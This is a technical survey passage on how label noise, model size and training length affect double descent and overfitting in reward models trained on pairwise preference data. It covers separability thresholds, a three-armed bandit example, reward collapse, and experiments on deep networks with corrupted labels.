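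In general, if the feature differences have no special alignment, the probability that a head with $p$ features can fit $n$ random labels equals the probability that $n-1$ fair coin tosses give fewer than $p$ heads. This probability is one half at $n = 2p$, and when $n$ and $p$ are large, it drops quickly from near 1 to near 0 as $n$ passes $2p$. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates the result in terms of $p/n$, with random labels separable when the ratio is above 1/2 and not separable when it is below.

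A head with 4,096 features therefore reaches the pure-noise threshold at 8,192 comparisons. It can fit all of 8,000 random labels about 98% of the time, but all of 8,400 only about 1% of the time.

### How signal moves the threshold

Real preference labels carry some signal, which makes them easier to separate. Candès and Sur calculated by how much, for Gaussian features and labels that follow the logistic model. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true reward gap across pairs. Let $V$ be the true gap of a comparison, chosen minus rejected, divided by $\tau$, so that $V$ is negative when the label contradicts the true reward. With $Z$ an independent standard normal variable, their boundary for a model without an intercept is equivalent to

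$$\frac{p}{n} = \min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z - tV,\,0)^2\right].$$

Roughly, the head puts weight $t$ on the one direction that tracks the true reward and uses its remaining $p-1$ directions to fit the labels still wrong after that. The expectation measures how much fitting is left per comparison. With no signal, $V$ is symmetric, the expectation is $(1+t^2)/2$, and the minimum is Cover's 1/2.

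The table gives the boundary for stronger signals, and the last column applies it to a head with 4,096 features.

| Standard deviation of the true gap, τ | Labels that contradict the true reward | Threshold, p/n | Comparisons at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 50% | 0.500 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.439 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.345 | 11,900 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.273 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.185 | 22,100 |

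Cleaner labels move the threshold to smaller $p/n$, and the threshold goes to zero as the signal grows without limit. If a developer keeps the head fixed and collects more comparisons, the reward model therefore stays in the interpolating region for longer when the annotators are reliable.

The threshold depends on the kind of label noise as well as its amount. Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on pairs with small gaps in true reward, and a small change in the weights is enough to fit them. If 22% of labels are instead flipped at random, starting from labels that all agree with the true reward, many errors fall on pairs with large gaps. The same calculation then gives a threshold of about 0.43 instead of 0.345, or 9,500 comparisons instead of 11,900. An experiment with random flips can therefore give a different threshold than natural disagreement would.

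The boundary is sharp in practice. Candès and Sur prove that the transition happens within a range of $p/n$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and their simulations with 4,000 examples match the formula closely. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to many other models of binary outcomes and to elliptical features, which include Gaussian ones. These theorems assume independent examples, but comparisons in a preference dataset often share a prompt or a response.

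### Test error around the threshold

Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculated the test error of such a classifier on both sides of the threshold. In their model, the label depends on $d$ Gaussian features, but the classifier uses only the first $p$. The omitted features act as extra noise, as in the misspecified regression of Hastie and colleagues. Training runs gradient descent on the logistic loss until it converges. Like the reward head, the classifier has no offset.

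As $p$ grows, the classification error falls, rises to a peak where the data become separable, and then falls again. The peak lies at a value of $p/n$ between 0 and 1/2 that depends on the signal. Simulations averaged over 500 datasets match the formulas. If every feature contributes equally to the label, the lowest error lies in the separable region for every signal strength plotted. If later features contribute less and less, the error can rise again when $p$ is large.

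Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, repeated the analysis for a classifier that minimises squared error on labels of +1 and −1. Its threshold is at $p = n$ whatever the data, and at that point its test error is 1/2, no better than guessing. In their comparison, the squared-error curve rises and falls steeply with model size, while the logistic curve is much flatter, even around its own threshold. Below the logistic threshold the two losses perform almost identically, and above $p = n$ logistic loss does better in every case they plot. For one of their feature models, though, squared error has the lower test error when each loss is used at its best model size.

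The flatter peak makes sense because classification error depends only on the direction of $w$. As the model approaches the logistic threshold from below, the fitted weights grow without limit, but making $w$ longer doesn't change any rankings. With squared error, noise dominates the direction as well. A developer who plots pairwise accuracy against reward head size should therefore expect a much smaller dip than the regression formula suggests.

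Unlike accuracy, held-out log loss depends on the length of $w$. The loss climbs towards infinity as the model approaches the threshold from below. Beyond the threshold, training to convergence makes $w$ infinitely long, so a single wrongly ranked test pair makes the loss infinite. For a linear head, log loss can therefore have a second descent only if training stops after a finite time or a penalty limits the weights.

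More training data can raise test error in classification, as it can in regression. With squared error and a model that used about half of the available features, Kini and Thrampoulidis found higher test error with three times as many training examples, because the larger sample put the model close to $p = n$.

### What near-zero loss means

Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1, one annotator has picked the better response, and training adjusts only the model's gap $g$, starting from zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the model's gap at time $t$ satisfies $g + e^g = t + 1$, so it grows roughly like the logarithm of $t$. It never stops growing, because a larger gap always lowers the loss.

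| Training time | Gap | Loss on the training label | Average loss on new labels for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 3.72 |

The best time to stop is 2.7, when the model's gap equals the true gap. After that, training loss keeps falling but predictions for new annotators get worse, although the model still ranks the pair correctly. In the 27 cases out of 100 where the annotator picked the worse response, the gap grows just as fast in the wrong direction, and the average loss on new labels in those cases reaches 5.05 by time 1,000.

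A training loss of zero would require a predicted probability of exactly 1 for every recorded choice, and therefore infinite gaps between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses. This contradicts the Bradley–Terry model that the developer is fitting, which treats labels as random. An exact fit can be correct in noise-free regression but never here, because even the true reward has a positive training loss.

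Statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights with the lowest training loss, does not exist on separable data. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) defines existence as every component of the estimate being finite. Even a finite estimate can be systematically biased when $p$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, and the known methods for correcting this bias work only when the estimate exists.

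In the separable region, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector, but the vector's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest training gap as large as possible for a given length of $w$. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, point out that maximising the margin is equivalent to finding the shortest weight vector that classifies every point well. This makes the result a close counterpart of ridgeless regression.

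The comparisons with the smallest gaps determine this direction. Each comparison's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is its gap, so a pair with a gap of 5 affects the weights about 150 times as strongly as one with a gap of 10. Late in training, almost all the change in the weights comes from the pairs that are hardest to fit. Many of these pairs will have wrong labels, because the rest of the data pushes their gaps the other way, so long training gives wrong labels disproportionate influence.

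A penalty on the weights stops the divergence even when the data are separable. In the one-comparison example, adding $\lambda g^2/2$ to the loss limits the gap to about 5.2 for $\lambda = 0.001$ and 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$. Both are well above the true value of 1, which requires a much larger penalty of $\lambda = 0.27$.

### One rare comparison: the three-armed bandit

Reward gaps can diverge even when a model is far from fitting all its labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with a three-armed bandit, a toy problem in which each arm, or action, stands for a different response to the same prompt. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, and arm 1 with arm 3 only once.

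The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2, of which about 731 favour arm 1, give an accurate estimate of the reward gap between them. Arm 3 appears in only one comparison, against arm 1, and has a 27% chance of winning it. No other comparison offsets the result, so the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in the winner's favour. With probability 0.27, the fully trained reward model therefore ranks arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1. A policy that maximises this reward then picks arm 3 and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

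The model has only two free gaps and 1,001 labels, so $p/n$ is about 0.002, far below any threshold in the table above. It gets about 269 training labels wrong, so it is nowhere near interpolation, yet one of its gaps is infinite. Candès and Sur call this kind of data quasi-completely separated, meaning that moving the weights in some direction keeps improving the fit to a few comparisons and leaves the fit to the others unchanged. Gaussian features produce such data with probability zero, so the phase boundary does not predict this case. In text, a feature that appears in only a handful of comparisons, such as a rare language or an unusual format, could have the same effect as arm 3.

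Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained model's expected loss exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. In this problem, the rare pair appears once on average, so it appears exactly once about 37% of the time. That single label is wrong 27% of the time, so the chance that the pair appears once with a wrong label is roughly 0.10. More data does not help if the rare pair still appears only once on average.

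They then ask what a single gradient step would do. Starting from equal scores, one step on the whole dataset gives

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\left[\big(n_+(a)-n_-(a)\big) - \big(n_+(a')-n_-(a')\big)\right],$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count an arm's wins and losses and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the unlucky case, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461, while arm 3 has a balance of +1. Arm 1 stays ahead by $460\alpha$. The wrong label is still in the data, but it can move the scores only by as much as any other label.

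This explains, in a simple setting, why very short training works and what its drawback is. A response can earn a high score after one step only if it has been compared often. An excellent response with two comparisons has a balance of at most +2, so it would rank far below a mediocre one with hundreds of wins. Keeping rarely compared responses from scoring high is useful when a policy is about to be optimized for high scores, but the scores may be far from the true rewards. Real training also differs from the theorem's setting because even a single pass takes many steps on small batches.

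In experiments with language models, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels sampled from a larger reward model under the Bradley–Terry model. Overfitting began after one or two epochs. They attribute both the overfitting and later overoptimisation to rare comparisons, though they acknowledge that bias in preference data may also contribute. Their remedy gradually replaces hard labels with the model's own probabilities.

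### Reward collapse

When a large reward model trains on rankings of several responses per prompt until it stops improving, its scores lose information about the prompt. Song and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it reward collapse. In Zhu and colleagues' summary, rewards in the terminal phase of training tend to look identical for open-ended and closed-ended prompts.

Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 1 and annotators rank three responses to each prompt. A model flexible enough to choose every score separately minimizes the preference loss by giving the top response 1, the bottom one 0 and, by symmetry, the middle one 0.5. For a question about a country's capital, with one right answer and two equally wrong ones, the true rewards might be 1, 0 and 0. For a request for a short story, with three good attempts, they might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After complete training, the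 model scores both sets of responses 1, 0.5 and 0, because these scores depend only on the ranking.

With only two responses per prompt, the same argument implies that the model gives every pair the largest score gap it can produce, whether the annotators saw a huge difference or none. Wrong labels make this worse, but it happens even with perfectly correct rankings, because they omit the size of each difference. The rankings remain correct, so pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem. A policy trained on these scores would learn to weight a trivial improvement in a story as heavily as getting a fact right.

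The theory predicts collapse at the end of training. When training stops early, the model still shares parameters across prompts, so clear and consistent differences produce larger reward gaps than doubtful ones.

### Where real reward models lie

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses a version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, whose final hidden state has 4,096 features. A linear head trained on these frozen features with 100,000 comparisons would have $p/n = 0.041$. By Candès and Sur's formula, it could fit every label only if about 2% or fewer contradicted the true reward. If the error rate is much higher, $p/n$ is well below the threshold for fitting every label. With 10,000 comparisons, $p/n$ would be 0.41, close to the threshold when about 30% of labels are wrong.

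With full fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 comparisons has 70,000 parameters per comparison, more than 1.7 million times the ratio for the frozen head. Counting parameters alone would put the fully fine-tuned model far beyond the peak and the other far below it, though both learn from the same data.

Neither count determines where the model is relative to the threshold, partly because separability describes what some set of weights could do, not what training finds. Candès and Sur's boundary does not depend on how much the features vary along each direction, provided they vary at all, so a direction with almost no variation counts as much as any other. But gradient descent takes a very long time to use such a direction, as it does in linear regression. A reward head may therefore be able to separate the training data and still make many training errors when a normal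 run ends.

Some sets of labels are also impossible to fit at any model size. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the dataset contains both $z$ and $-z$, and no weight vector gives both a positive gap. A fully tuned network can't fit both labels either, because it assigns each response one score, and for the same reason it can't fit a preference cycle. A dataset that keeps conflicting votes for a pair therefore has a minimum training error above zero. Merging the votes into one majority label removes this minimum, so a model that could not interpolate the original dataset can interpolate the merged one.

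A fully tuned reward model with one label per pair usually has enough capacity to fit the wrong labels, so how many it fits depends mostly on the training procedure. Even in a model far below the interpolation threshold, reward gaps can grow without bound on rare kinds of comparison, as in the bandit example.

### Guarantees for short training and for deep networks

Im and Li prove a guarantee for training that stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They study methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to a reward defined by the policy's probabilities.

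In their model, features lie on a sphere in two clusters, one for prompts where one answer is preferred and one for prompts where the other is. Each label flips with probability $\epsilon$. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error on clean test data is at most

$$C\exp\left(-\frac{d\,a^2}{5(2+a)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $a$ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds for every flip rate up to slightly below 1/2, and the margin below 1/2 shrinks as the dataset grows. With $a = 1/8$, the exponential is about 0.002 for 4,096 features but 0.47 for 512, so the guarantee is useful for the wide model and nearly empty for the narrow one.

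Flipping a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels raises the amount of data needed by at least a factor of about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. This factor is 4 when 25% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are flipped. More data helps because training averages over the labels. When most labels in a cluster are right, the first steps of training move the boundary in the right direction, and the flipped labels only slow it down.

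Their experiments agree with this theory. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that a model with a given personality trait would or wouldn't endorse, and flipped up to half of the labels. Test accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for traits whose positive and negative examples were further apart in the model's features. But agreeing or disagreeing with a statement is a much simpler task than ranking two long answers, and real comparisons may not form two clear clusters.

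The theorem supports early stopping, but it cannot show whether a peak exists, because it covers a stage of training before the model fits the wrong labels. The interpolation threshold comes after that stage.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, instead analyse deep networks that fully minimise the training loss. They bound the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. As the network grows, one part of their bound shrinks and another increases, so the bound follows the textbook U-shaped curve, with its minimum at the best network size.

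Two of their assumptions exclude the failures described above. The true reward must be bounded, and every pair of actions must have enough comparisons. They measure this coverage by an eigenvalue of the matrix that records how often each pair appears, and the error bound is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue. In the three-armed bandit the eigenvalue is about 0.0015, which multiplies the bound by more than 600.

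The bound on regret falls faster with reward error when preferences are clear. Without any assumption about how decisive annotators are, cutting the squared error of the estimated reward by a factor of 8 only halves the bound. If the best response always wins by a clear margin, the same cut reduces the bound by nearly a factor of 8, because small errors in the scores then rarely change which response comes first.

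Luo and colleagues also ran a sweep that comes close to a direct test. They trained networks of 64 to about 20 million parameters on 16,384 simulated comparisons, with Bradley–Terry labels in one version, and repeated each configuration 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, and then rose. They report no second descent, even though the largest networks had about 1,200 parameters per comparison. An upper bound cannot rule one out, and very deep networks of this plain type can be hard to train for reasons unrelated to label noise. Still, the sweep does not support the idea that having far more parameters than comparisons is enough to protect a reward model from noisy labels.

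## Experiments on deep networks with corrupted labels

Researchers have measured how many wrong labels deep networks fit in ordinary training runs and how much accuracy the networks lose by fitting them. Neither the regression formulas nor the separability boundary predicts these quantities. The experiments, mostly on image classifiers, corrupt a known share of the training labels and then vary network size, training length or the number of examples.

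### The founding experiment

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. Their main network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. They varied its width, the number of filters in each layer, from very narrow up to the standard size.

They switched between 0 and 20% of the labels to a random incorrect class. They chose the wrong labels once, before training, so a network got the same wrong label each time it trained on a given image. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs (about 1.6 million steps of 128 images each). They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty.

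Networks trained on corrupted labels showed double descent as they got wider, and their test error peaked near the width at which training error approached zero. More label noise made the peak higher. Most of the experiments scored the networks against correct test labels, so noise in the test set does not explain the result.

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) repeated the experiment on several kinds of network in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*. One was a small network trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. With the original labels, its training error reached zero at about 15 hidden units, and its test error kept falling as they added more. A clear peak in test error appeared only after they replaced 10% or 20% of the labels with random digits. One random digit in ten matches the correct label by chance, so about 9% or 18% of the labels were wrong.

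### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues formally define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure $T$ as

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T) = \max\left\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\left[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\right] \le \epsilon\,\right\}.$$

Here $S$ is a set of $n$ training examples from the distribution $D$, $T(S)$ is the network that the procedure produces from them, and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the network's average error on those examples. The procedure includes the number of training steps and any regularisation, so one architecture can have many values of EMC. They hypothesise that raising EMC lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above $n$. When EMC is close to $n$, raising it may lower or increase test error.

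"Deep Double Descent" sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 as a rule of thumb, which is generous when labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network can get all the correct labels right, memorise none of the wrong ones, and still count as fitting its data. If 25% are wrong, it has to memorise at least 60% of them. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how wide the critical zone is, which makes it hard to refute. EMC is a good way to organise the results, but it cannot show exactly where a particular reward model lies relative to that zone.

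Anything that makes the training set harder to fit pushes the peak towards larger networks. Label noise does this, as do extra examples and data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Longer training moves the peak towards smaller networks, because it gives them time to fit the training set.

Whether a single network's test error peaks during training depends on the network's size. With 20% of the labels wrong, a wide ResNet went through the full double descent. A medium-sized ResNet only just reached the threshold by the end of training. Its test error followed a U-shaped curve, so it did best when training stopped early. A narrow ResNet never came close to fitting its labels, and more training always helped.

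### Peaks without added noise

On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet curve had a plateau around the threshold instead of a peak. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ResNets and simpler convolutional networks both had a peak even without added label noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak in test loss when they trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate German into English and English into French. They added no label noise and used 10% label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the correct word to the rest of the vocabulary. Smoothing discourages extreme confidence, but it did not prevent the peak. They measured per-word perplexity, a form of log loss, so the result does not show that the share of wrong predictions also peaked.

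The translation task also showed most clearly that extra data can do harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared training sets of 4,000 and 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger set gave lower test loss at most model sizes, but its test loss peaked at a larger model size. Some models with sizes between the two peaks therefore did worse with 4.5 times as much data. The effect was milder in image classifiers, where four times as many examples brought no improvement over a range of model sizes.

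Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause of the peak in test error is misspecification, not noise. Suppose a fixed but very complicated formula determines which images get a wrong label and what that label is. An ideal classifier could predict all of these labels, since none of them is random. But they would affect a network that cannot learn the formula exactly as noise does, so its test error would show the same peak.

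A reward model could therefore show a peak even if its annotators were perfectly consistent. If annotators checked facts that the model cannot check, their choices would look random given the information available to the model.

### Early stopping, weight decay and ensembles

Nakkiran and colleagues tracked test error throughout training to see how well each network would have done if training had stopped at the best time. Most of the peaks disappeared under this optimal stopping. The exception was the ResNet on clean CIFAR-100, whose error still peaked as width increased, and they have no full explanation for this. In the translation experiments, more data always helped when both models were stopped optimally. They never saw extra data do harm under optimal stopping, but they know of no reason why it couldn't.

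The best stopping point in these comparisons is chosen with hindsight. In practice, a stopping rule can use only the error curve so far, and a rule that halts training when the error first rises can stop too soon. With 10% of the labels wrong, some networks had lower test error at the end of training than at their first minimum.

Weight decay also controls effective complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with 20% wrong labels and varied the penalty from 0 to 0.1. They saw a pattern very similar to the one for network size, with a weaker penalty corresponding to a larger network. A badly chosen penalty can therefore leave a network at the peak in test error. In a separate paper on tuned ridge regression, Nakkiran and colleagues observe that double descent in practice occurs mostly where regularisation is absent or too weak.

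Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that weight decay had the same effect in a very different task. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113. Each network was trained for 200,000 epochs on half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with a random wrong answer. Double descent appeared with three optimisers and several activation functions, and stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks.

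Liu and Lu also tried networks that treat $a+b$ and $b+a$ identically. Such a network cannot memorise different wrong answers for the two orders, so it cannot fit every label at any width, and its test accuracy did not vary steadily with size. They suggest that tuning the penalty may help more than adding parameters in this case. A reward model trained on contradictory votes about the same pair similarly cannot fit every label.

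Ensembles give some evidence about why the threshold is so harmful. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets with 15% wrong labels and combined their predictions by vote. This helped most near the threshold, which fits their view that a network there can barely fit its data and is very sensitive to each wrong label. But each network had its own random set of wrong labels, so voting cancelled errors in the labels as well as differences between networks. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons would share their wrong labels and might gain less from being combined.

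### Why test error can peak during training

A peak over training time can occur without interpolation. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) describes a case with two features and far more examples than features. The first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1.5. The second has a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true weight of 10. Each contributes $1.5^2 \times 1^2 = 10^2 \times 0.15^2 = 2.25$ to the initial error.

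With a step size of 0.05 for both features, gradient descent halves the first feature's contribution in about 7 steps and the second's in about 308. Once the first weight is about right, further steps fit it to the noise, and its part of the error rises slowly. Much later, the second feature lowers the total error again. Each feature's error follows a U-shaped curve, and adding two such curves with minima at different times can produce double descent.

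A larger step size for the slow feature lines up the two minima. This removes the peak and lowers the smallest error early stopping can reach. Heckel and Yilmaz applied the idea to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the rest. Slowing it down removed the peak and improved the best early-stopped error. In a ResNet18, slowing down the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

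This is an objection to explaining training-time peaks through effective complexity. In the five-layer network, the variance of the predictions rose throughout training, whereas in the standard account of the model-size peak, variance rises and then falls. A reward model whose validation loss rises and then falls may therefore be far from its interpolation threshold. The rise and fall may instead occur because its new reward head and its pretrained layers learn at different speeds.

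Fitting every label does not guarantee a second descent either. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, switched 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels to another class and trained three fully connected networks. All three eventually fit clean and wrong labels about equally well. The largest showed a second descent that began after about 7,000 epochs, but the two smaller ones showed none in a million epochs.

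### Which labels a network fits first

Early stopping protects against wrong labels only if the network learns the correct ones first. This happened in the experiments of Kubo and colleagues, where the largest network learned almost only correct labels for the first 100 epochs. Its test loss rose while it fitted the wrong ones.

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, measured memorisation directly in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They selected 25% or 50% of the training labels for random relabelling. After 50 epochs, the network gave the assigned wrong label for 7–11% of the corrupted images and the original correct label for 71–79%. If its answers other than the correct label were spread evenly over the nine other classes, it would match the assigned wrong label for 2–3% of these images by chance. The network had therefore begun to memorise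 the wrong labels but was far from interpolation.

However, the wrong labels had already affected the network's internal activations. Sun and colleagues compared the activations for corrupted and clean images, using a measure of loop-like structure in the cloud of points they form. They found no difference at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the measure was 29% higher for the corrupted images at the lower noise setting and 37% higher at the higher one. Stopping training before a network repeats its wrong labels may therefore be too late to keep those labels from affecting it.

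Liu and Lu found the opposite order. In their arithmetic task, networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, with every optimiser they tried. The same happened in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They attribute this to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset and a wrong label can influence the update more than a correct one. Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512 images. Reward models also train on small batches, which makes them more likely to fit correct labels first, though this is not guaranteed.

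### When a stopping rule goes wrong

The study closest in form to preference learning is *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, in which Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a network to choose between two labels, aeroplane and ship. The network had 67,396 parameters and only 300 training images, 10% of them mislabelled. Validation loss rose and then fell again only if the validation labels were noisy too. With noisy training labels and clean validation labels, the loss could level off early, which "may also mislead early stopping algorithms" into ending training too soon. With 3,000 images and the same share of wrong labels, the double descent disappeared.

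Noisy validation labels are not always needed to see a peak, since Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks against clean test labels. But noisy validation labels matter for reward models, whose held-out comparisons usually come from the same annotators as the training set. Dubost and colleagues recommend less conservative stopping rules when all labels are noisy. For a reward model, that would mean more passes through the data and more memorised labels, and results from 300 images are weak evidence for taking that risk.

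They also found that whether double descent appeared could depend on the learning rate. It appeared when the rate was too small, and a higher rate could hide it because training passed the peak between two measurements. Widely spaced checkpoints can therefore miss a peak, just as widely spaced model sizes can.

### The final ascent

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough noise relative to the number of examples, test loss starts rising again at large widths, well past the interpolation threshold. They call this the final ascent. It can follow a complete double descent or replace the second descent, and it makes an intermediate width best.

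They explain it with ridge regression on random features. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, the model has $p$ features, and $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$ measures noise relative to sample size. As the model widens, its bias falls, but the part of the error that comes from label noise grows. The table shows this part, calculated from their formula in the limit of many more examples than dimensions, with the ridge penalty scaled by the number of examples per dimension.

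| Features per input dimension, p/d | No penalty | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50κ | 0.42κ | 0.19κ |
| 1 | 1.00κ | 0.71κ | 0.33κ |
| 2 | 1.00κ | 0.91κ | 0.54κ |
| 10 | 1.00κ | 0.99κ | 0.90κ |

Without a penalty, the noise term stops growing once there are as many features as input dimensions. A penalty lowers the noise term at every width, but by much less in very wide models, where the term climbs back towards κ. This is why Xue and colleagues report that stronger regularisation makes the final ascent worse, since the penalty helps intermediate models more than the widest ones in the table, though it does not harm the widest.

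The climb depends on keeping the penalty fixed. In this model, the combined strength of the features grows with width, so the same penalty has less and less effect. Increasing the penalty in proportion to width should flatten the curve, consistent with the ridge theorem that larger models do no worse when each uses its best penalty. Developers who use the same penalty for every model size would not get this benefit.

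Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. When they trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, test loss showed an ordinary double descent at a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final ascent at 0.001. More data counteracted the ascent. With 60% noise, it appeared when they used a twentieth of the images but not when they used a fifth.

At 40% noise on the full dataset, the ascent appeared when label errors depended on the class but not when they were spread evenly over the classes. Class-dependent errors produced it even at 30% noise. Training methods designed to resist wrong labels did not remove the ascent, and in some cases they strengthened it.

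Class-dependent noise is probably the better analogy for preference data, because annotators share habits such as favouring long answers. Luo and colleagues also found that intermediate network sizes performed best in their sweep on simulated preference data, but their results do not show whether the cause was the same.

### Where large networks put the wrong labels

Past the threshold, a large network reproduces every wrong label in its training set and still classifies most new images correctly. To explain this, Gu and colleagues examined the last hidden layer. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar representations in that layer and checked which class was most common among them. In large networks, it was usually the mislabelled image's true class, and the share of mislabelled images for which this was true rose and fell with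 test accuracy. For example, a large network would usually represent a ship labelled "frog" much like other ships, even though it had learned to output "frog" for that image.

The exception is fairly broad, though. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured how sharply the training loss changes when an image changes slightly. Sharpness peaked near the threshold, especially around mislabelled images. In large networks the loss was smooth, and the network confidently gave the wrong label to a wide range of altered versions of a mislabelled image. If reward models behave the same way, one wrong comparison could distort the scores of many close variants of a response, even if average accuracy stays high.

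Label noise may do most of its damage in the last layer. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same network from different random starting weights and tested whether images that were close together in one copy's hidden features were also close in another's. The mismatch between copies also followed a double descent, and it fell towards zero in very wide networks at every noise level. With moderate noise, the hidden features of wide networks were also nearly equivalent to those learned from clean labels, but the output scores were not. The mismatch between copies' output scores also persisted whenever the labels were noisy.

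Liu and Lu took this idea furthest. A network trained on modular addition represents the rule with periodic waves in its weights, and they kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. The filtered network reached nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The original network had learned the rule, but memorised answers were hiding it. A more general method of separating neurons recovered much less. Liu and Lu's filter works because mathematicians know what a correct solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody has a comparable formula for human preferences.

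### Repeated text in language models

Language models can show double descent without any wrong labels if part of their training data is repeated too often. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were new text and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

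Repeating a large sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample a huge number of times. The damage was greatest in between, where training loss on the repeated text approached zero. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating about 0.1% of the data 100 times, which raised its test loss almost to that of a model with 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at this level of repetition the model can only just memorise the text, and uses much of its capacity to do so.

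When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. When 50% were repeats, it stayed flat for a long stretch instead of rising. Average test loss also understated the harm to particular skills. When 3% of the data were repeats, average test loss worsened as if the model were 1.15 times smaller, but the model's ability to copy a passage worsened as if it were three times smaller.

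Preference data can have a similar imbalance within a single pass. If annotators rank several responses to a prompt, each response appears in several comparisons, while a response from an ordinary pair appears once. But responses usually repeat far fewer than 100 times, and Hernandez and colleagues trained from scratch on the repeated text instead of fine-tuning on it.

### From image classes to preference pairs

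The image and arithmetic experiments establish that the double descent peak occurs in deep networks, that it moves with the point where a training procedure can just fit its labels, and that label noise makes it larger. Their noise levels do not carry over to preference data, because errors in a ten-class label can be spread across nine wrong classes, while every error in a pairwise comparison supports the same wrong answer.

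| Task | Share of wrong labels | Share for each wrong answer | Correct answer against each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 2.2% | 36 to 1 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 80% | 0.7% | 28 to 1 |
| Preference pairs | 20% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Preference pairs | 40% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |

The signal in preference data is therefore weaker at the same noise level. Recovering a rule from labels that are 80% wrong is not possible with preference data, because a model trained on comparisons with 80% of the labels flipped would learn the reverse of the true preference.

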